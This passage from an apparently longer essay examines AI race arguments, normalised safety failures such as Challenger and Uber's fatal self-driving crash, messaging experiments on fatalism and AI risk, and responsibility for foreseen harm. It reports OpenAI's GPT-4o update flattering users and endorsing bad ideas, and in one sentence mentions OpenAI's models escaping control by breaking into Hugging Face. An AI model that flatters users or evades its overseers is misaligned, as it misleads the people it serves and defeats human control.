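Altman made this case in a July 2025 interview. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, he said that if OpenAI did not move quickly someone else would, and the people most mindful of AI's effects on society might then lose control of it. Anthropic gives a similar reason for existing, which is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and critic of the companies, accepts part of this. According to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI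 arms race*, he told the news agency AFP that he believes the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive.

Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. If we stop, others will build the same system.
2. They will build it about as soon as we would have.
3. Their system will be no safer than ours.
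4. Our taking part does not make them hurry or take more risks.

If all four are true, stopping prevents no harm and may increase it.

The first premise is often true, but even then the second can be false. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Two computer science graduates published their own copy that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. One company's restraint had delayed public access to such a model by about six months. That delay matters little if nobody uses the time, but it could matter a great deal to a regulator about to finish a safety standard.

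When a company withdraws a product that causes everyday harms, a rival seldom replaces all of it. If the maker of faulty dosing software takes it off the market, 70 of its 100 hospitals might switch to an equally faulty product and 30 might go back to calculating doses by hand. The withdrawal would prevent 30 per cent of the harm, minus any harm from the pharmacists' own mistakes.

Each developer believes it is more careful than the rest, so they cannot all be right about the third premise. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google with advanced AI, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic partly because they wanted more attention to safety. Whatever their merits, both companies added to the competition.

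There is also evidence against the fourth premise. In February 2023 Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival chatbot the day before. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

This effect can outweigh the benefit of having a careful developer in the race. In the invented example below, a careful developer's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 10 per cent chance. If both take part, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system's risk counts.

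| What the careful developer does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stays out, so the rival finishes first | 10% |
| Takes part without affecting the rival | 7.5% |
| Takes part, and the race raises both risks by half | 11.25% |

Taking part makes things worse if the race raises both risks by more than a third. Nobody has measured how much an AI race raises them, so a developer that says its presence makes the world safer is guessing at the size of that increase.

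Governments make the same argument about one another, though in 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union. His decision helped bring about an international ban in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly broke it on a huge scale, so American restraint did not stop the Soviet programme.

If, as Russell says, company heads would each gladly stop provided the others did too, the obstacle is a lack of trust, and a rule that binds everyone would give them what they want. Russell blames governments, and calls their failure to act "a total dereliction of duty". Companies that share his view should be asking for such a rule. Their record is mixed. For example, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, but OpenAI had opposed the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

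### How tolerated flaws become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described another way expecting problems can weaken safety. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. She used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process by which people in an organisation become so used to departures from a standard that they stop seeing them as departures.

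Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design required that hot gas never damage them, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind it, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, engineers compared it with the limit they had calculated instead of the original requirement. By 1985 most flights returned with damaged seals.

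On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer recommended waiting for warmer weather, because cold stiffens rubber. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's own managers overruled the engineers. Kroll and colleagues treat this as a warning that managers ignored. In Vaughan's account, however, the same engineers had helped to approve the earlier damage, and most people involved were following the rules.

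The shuttle's 24 successful flights had made the seals look safer than they were. A run of 24 successes is compatible with a risk of disaster as high as about 12 per cent per flight, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

Something similar happened at Uber. In March 2018 one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a public road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before the car responded to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. It had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking and cut the number of people supervising each car from two to one.

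Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed Uber executives to warn that the company's test cars had been damaged almost every other day in February. Minor collisions had apparently become routine, as the eroded rings had. The delay, by contrast, was deliberate. Uber's engineers had accepted one kind of error to reduce another, and had relied on the human supervisor to make up for it.

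Companies can also override a concern because nobody has quantified it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had scored well on the usual tests, users in a trial had liked it, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. As with Challenger, people with a well-founded worry could not produce the data that would have won the argument, though here the flaw was new, so nobody had grown used to it. OpenAI said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

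Anyone who releases a product must accept some risk, but this need not lead to drift. Before testing, a developer can write down how many dangerous errors it will tolerate and who must stop the release if there are more. The shuttle engineers also had a limit, but they revised it after seeing the damage.

### Experiments on fatalistic messages

Many climate campaigners worry that people who believe it is too late will give up. Researchers have tested this on the public, though seldom with truly fatalistic messages.

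In one of the closest tests, 1,115 Americans saw a climate appeal with an optimistic ending, a pessimistic ending that left room for hope, or an ending that suggested it was too late to turn things around. They then rated how far they agreed that their own actions influence climate change. The three groups gave almost the same answers, with no measurable difference between them. People who found the appeal more emotionally intense tended to believe more strongly in their own influence, but the two pessimistic endings were only somewhat more intense than the optimistic one. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that pessimism either discourages people from acting or motivates them.

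Another experiment measured 1,760 Americans' support for the climate parts of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. Independents were less supportive after reading a bleak introduction about extinction and warming that might soon outpace people's ability to adapt. The finding concerns only one of three political groups, so it could be due to chance, and readers were never told that action was useless.

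In the largest study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested messages designed to cause negative emotions, along with ten other approaches, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The negative messages raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American that these messages had no effect on people's beliefs or their support for climate policies. The messages also seemed to reduce effort on a tedious online task that paid for real trees. This may be partly because the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, leaving participants with less patience for the task. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting in the main analysis.

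Other experiments also found small effects. *Tipping points ahead* compared predictions of gradual warming with predictions of sudden, self-reinforcing change, and found no significant difference in how much people thought they could achieve, alone or together. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* tested the message most like "companies and governments will never act". It gave people negative information about whether the political system responds to citizens, which lowered their belief that it does.

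*Wired to fail* (2026) describes a plan to test more directly, in spring 2026, whether people do less about climate change after reading that human psychology makes inaction natural. Its abstract predates the results.

Experiments on public attitudes to AI risk have mostly tested the effects of fear rather than fatalism. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or no article. The frightening article raised the share who gave the risk the highest possible rating from 2 to 9 per cent, and increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. The hopeful article increased that support at least as much as the frightening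 one, partly because its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work. Roniger warns that this was a first study and that it tested too many things at once.

High estimates of risk do not seem to make people indifferent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk. After the talk, their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, had risen from 50 to 70 per cent, and they gave the problem a higher priority. However, the survey had no comparison group, and people who go to such a talk are probably more willing to act than most.

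Extinction may be a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most. Urgency does not necessarily help either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a randomised survey by Menon and Zhang in which people who read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it would arrive in 2060.

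The most direct evidence on fatalism about AI comes from interviews and group discussions reported in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Some participants began by describing AI as an outside force taking over society. After reading that AI is a computer process without human awareness, they began to treat it as something people can control. The discussion groups had only 36 members in total (FrameWorks Institute, *Methods Supplement*, 2026). The message may also work by giving false comfort, because an AI system need not be conscious to escape control, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

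Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that one gloomy message makes people give up. They are much less informative about the effect of hearing for years that disaster is certain. They also tested members of the public, but fatalism would do the most damage among the engineers, executives and officials who decide how much to spend on safety.

### The danger of promising zero harm

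Denying that serious accidents can happen may damage safety more than expecting them does. Before 2011, Japan's nuclear industry assured the public that a severe accident was practically impossible. In 2012 TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, admitted it had feared that adding protection against severe accidents would make people think the existing plants were unsafe, contrary to its earlier assurances.

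Promises of zero harm may also encourage people to hide problems. If a hospital tells its board that the dosing software will never injure anyone, staff will be tempted to record an overdose as a nurse's mistake, and managers may stop training pharmacists to work without the software. *UK construction safety: a zero paradox?* (Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty, 2017) compared large British building firms and found slightly more deaths and serious injuries at those with "zero accident" policies. Such accidents are rare and the firms differed in other ways, so the policies may not have caused the difference, but there was no sign that they helped.

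Sweden's Vision Zero avoids this problem because its goal is zero road deaths, but its engineers still plan for drivers' mistakes.

### Responsibility for harm foreseen only in general

A developer usually knows that its product will hurt some people but not whom, when or how. This makes it harder to say what the developer is responsible for, even setting aside what a court could make it pay.

Suppose the maker of the dosing software leaves out a check, knowing that this will raise the number of injured patients from 10 a year to 15. Afterwards, nobody can tell which of the 15 the check would have protected, and the chance for any one of them is only one in three. If the company were responsible only for injuries that someone could trace to its decision, it would be responsible for none, even though the decision injured five more people a year. It makes more sense to hold the company responsible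 for the extra risk it chose to impose, regardless of who was injured.

Despite the other ten injuries, the company may have done nothing wrong by selling the software if doctors would have injured 30 patients without it. This assumes that patients and doctors knew the risk and that no reasonable precaution would have prevented more of the injuries. The company may still owe help to the people who were hurt, since it profits from a product that it knew would injure someone.

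In practice, blame often falls on the person closest to the accident. The supervisor in the Uber car had been streaming a television programme on a phone, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. Researchers had known for decades that people lose concentration when they watch a machine that rarely requires intervention. Uber could therefore expect that a supervisor would eventually look away, even though it could not know who or when, and the safety board criticised it for doing too little about this.

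That someone else would have done the same is a weak defence. When ten soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner, each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died even without his bullet. If that excused each of them, nobody would be responsible for the death.

Expecting harm can still be a reason to take part in dangerous work, if taking part makes the outcome better. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but can get a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Williams thought that George should accept if judged by consequences alone, but that this reasoning left out something important about what George himself would be doing. AI developers who say they are in George's position are relying on consequences, so they need to show that they are slowing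 the dangerous work down or making it safer. George could slow the work by doing his own job slowly, but a company racing to build the most capable model cannot use the same defence.
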